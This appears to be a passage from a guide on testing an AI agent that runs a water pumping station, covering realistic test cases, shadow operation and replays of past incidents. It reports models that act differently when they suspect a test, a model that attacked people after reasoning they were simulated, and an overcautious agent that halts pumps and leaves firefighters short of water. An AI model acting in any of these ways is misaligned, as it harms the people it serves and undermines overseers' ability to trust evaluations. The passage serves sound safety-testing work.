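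She can also make the cases harder to recognise as tests. Invented cases have telltale features, such as round numbers, sensors without noise and frost that arrives at exactly 5 p.m., so it is better to start from a recorded day and change one reading. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models for sabotage in a simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, and also measured whether the models could tell such tests from real deployment. AISI has also taken summaries of tasks from staff members' real use of a coding agent and run them in the simulated setting. This separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Ines could do the same by giving the agent a real request from last week inside her simulation.

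Some agents will suspect they are being tested, however realistic the test is. If an agent keeps a limit while it thinks it is in a test, that is weaker evidence than usual, but a breach still counts in full. An agent that lets water stand because it believes the frost is simulated might believe the same on a real night. In the simulated replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

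### Shadow operation and incident replay

In shadow operation, the agent receives live readings from the station and makes all its decisions, but its commands go only to a log while Ruth runs the pumps. Nobody has to read 96 proposals a day, as they would in advice-only operation. Because the readings are real, they give the agent few clues that its commands have no effect.

OpenAI has developed something similar for chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes removing identifying details from recent real conversations and having a new model continue them before its release. OpenAI argues that evidence from real use is less affected by models behaving differently when tested, and notes that because such conversations are private, outside researchers rarely have them. A pumping station has an advantage because it owns its records and they contain little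 personal information.

Ines checks the logged commands against the limits. She shouldn't count every difference from Ruth's decisions as an error, because the station wants an agent that finds cheaper plans. Commands that differ from Ruth's decisions but break no known limit can go to the blind judges, who may recognise a limit that nobody has recorded yet.

As in advice-only operation, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own choices. Ines can partly correct this by starting her simulation from the real situation at several times each day and running the agent's plan until midnight.

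Shadow operation is also slow. At five frosty nights a year, 60 trials would take 12 years. Replaying old records is much faster, because 12 past winters already contain about 60 frosty nights. But the agent must not have learned from those winters, so if Ines reserves 12 of Ruth's 18 winters for testing, only six remain for training, with about 30 frosty nights. She should also replay the old evenings with today's hourly prices, because the agent would have no reason to stop the pumps on an evening when electricity was cheap.

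Past accidents and near misses are worth replaying as tests because they show how a limit fails under real conditions. After pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and monitoring, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement.

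The overflowing tank that Mike Karl found in 2003 and the tower at Texas City would both make good test cases for the station, because in each the level reading was wrong while liquid kept flowing in. Suppose the pumps deliver 40 litres a second for three hours while the town uses 10. The surplus is 324 cubic metres, which should raise the level by about 1.6 metres in a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres, but in the replay the screen shows a steady 3.0 metres. An agent that trusts the screen keeps pumping and, as far as it can tell, stays within its written limits, while one that compares the water going in with the water going out should stop and call someone.

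A language model may recognise a famous accident from its training, so Ines should change the names, numbers and order of events. She also needs a paired version in which the level stays steady for a harmless reason. For example, firefighters could be drawing 30 litres a second, which a flow meter on the outlet would show. An agent that stops the pumps in both versions has learned to treat any steady reading as dangerous, and in the second version it would leave the firefighters short of water.
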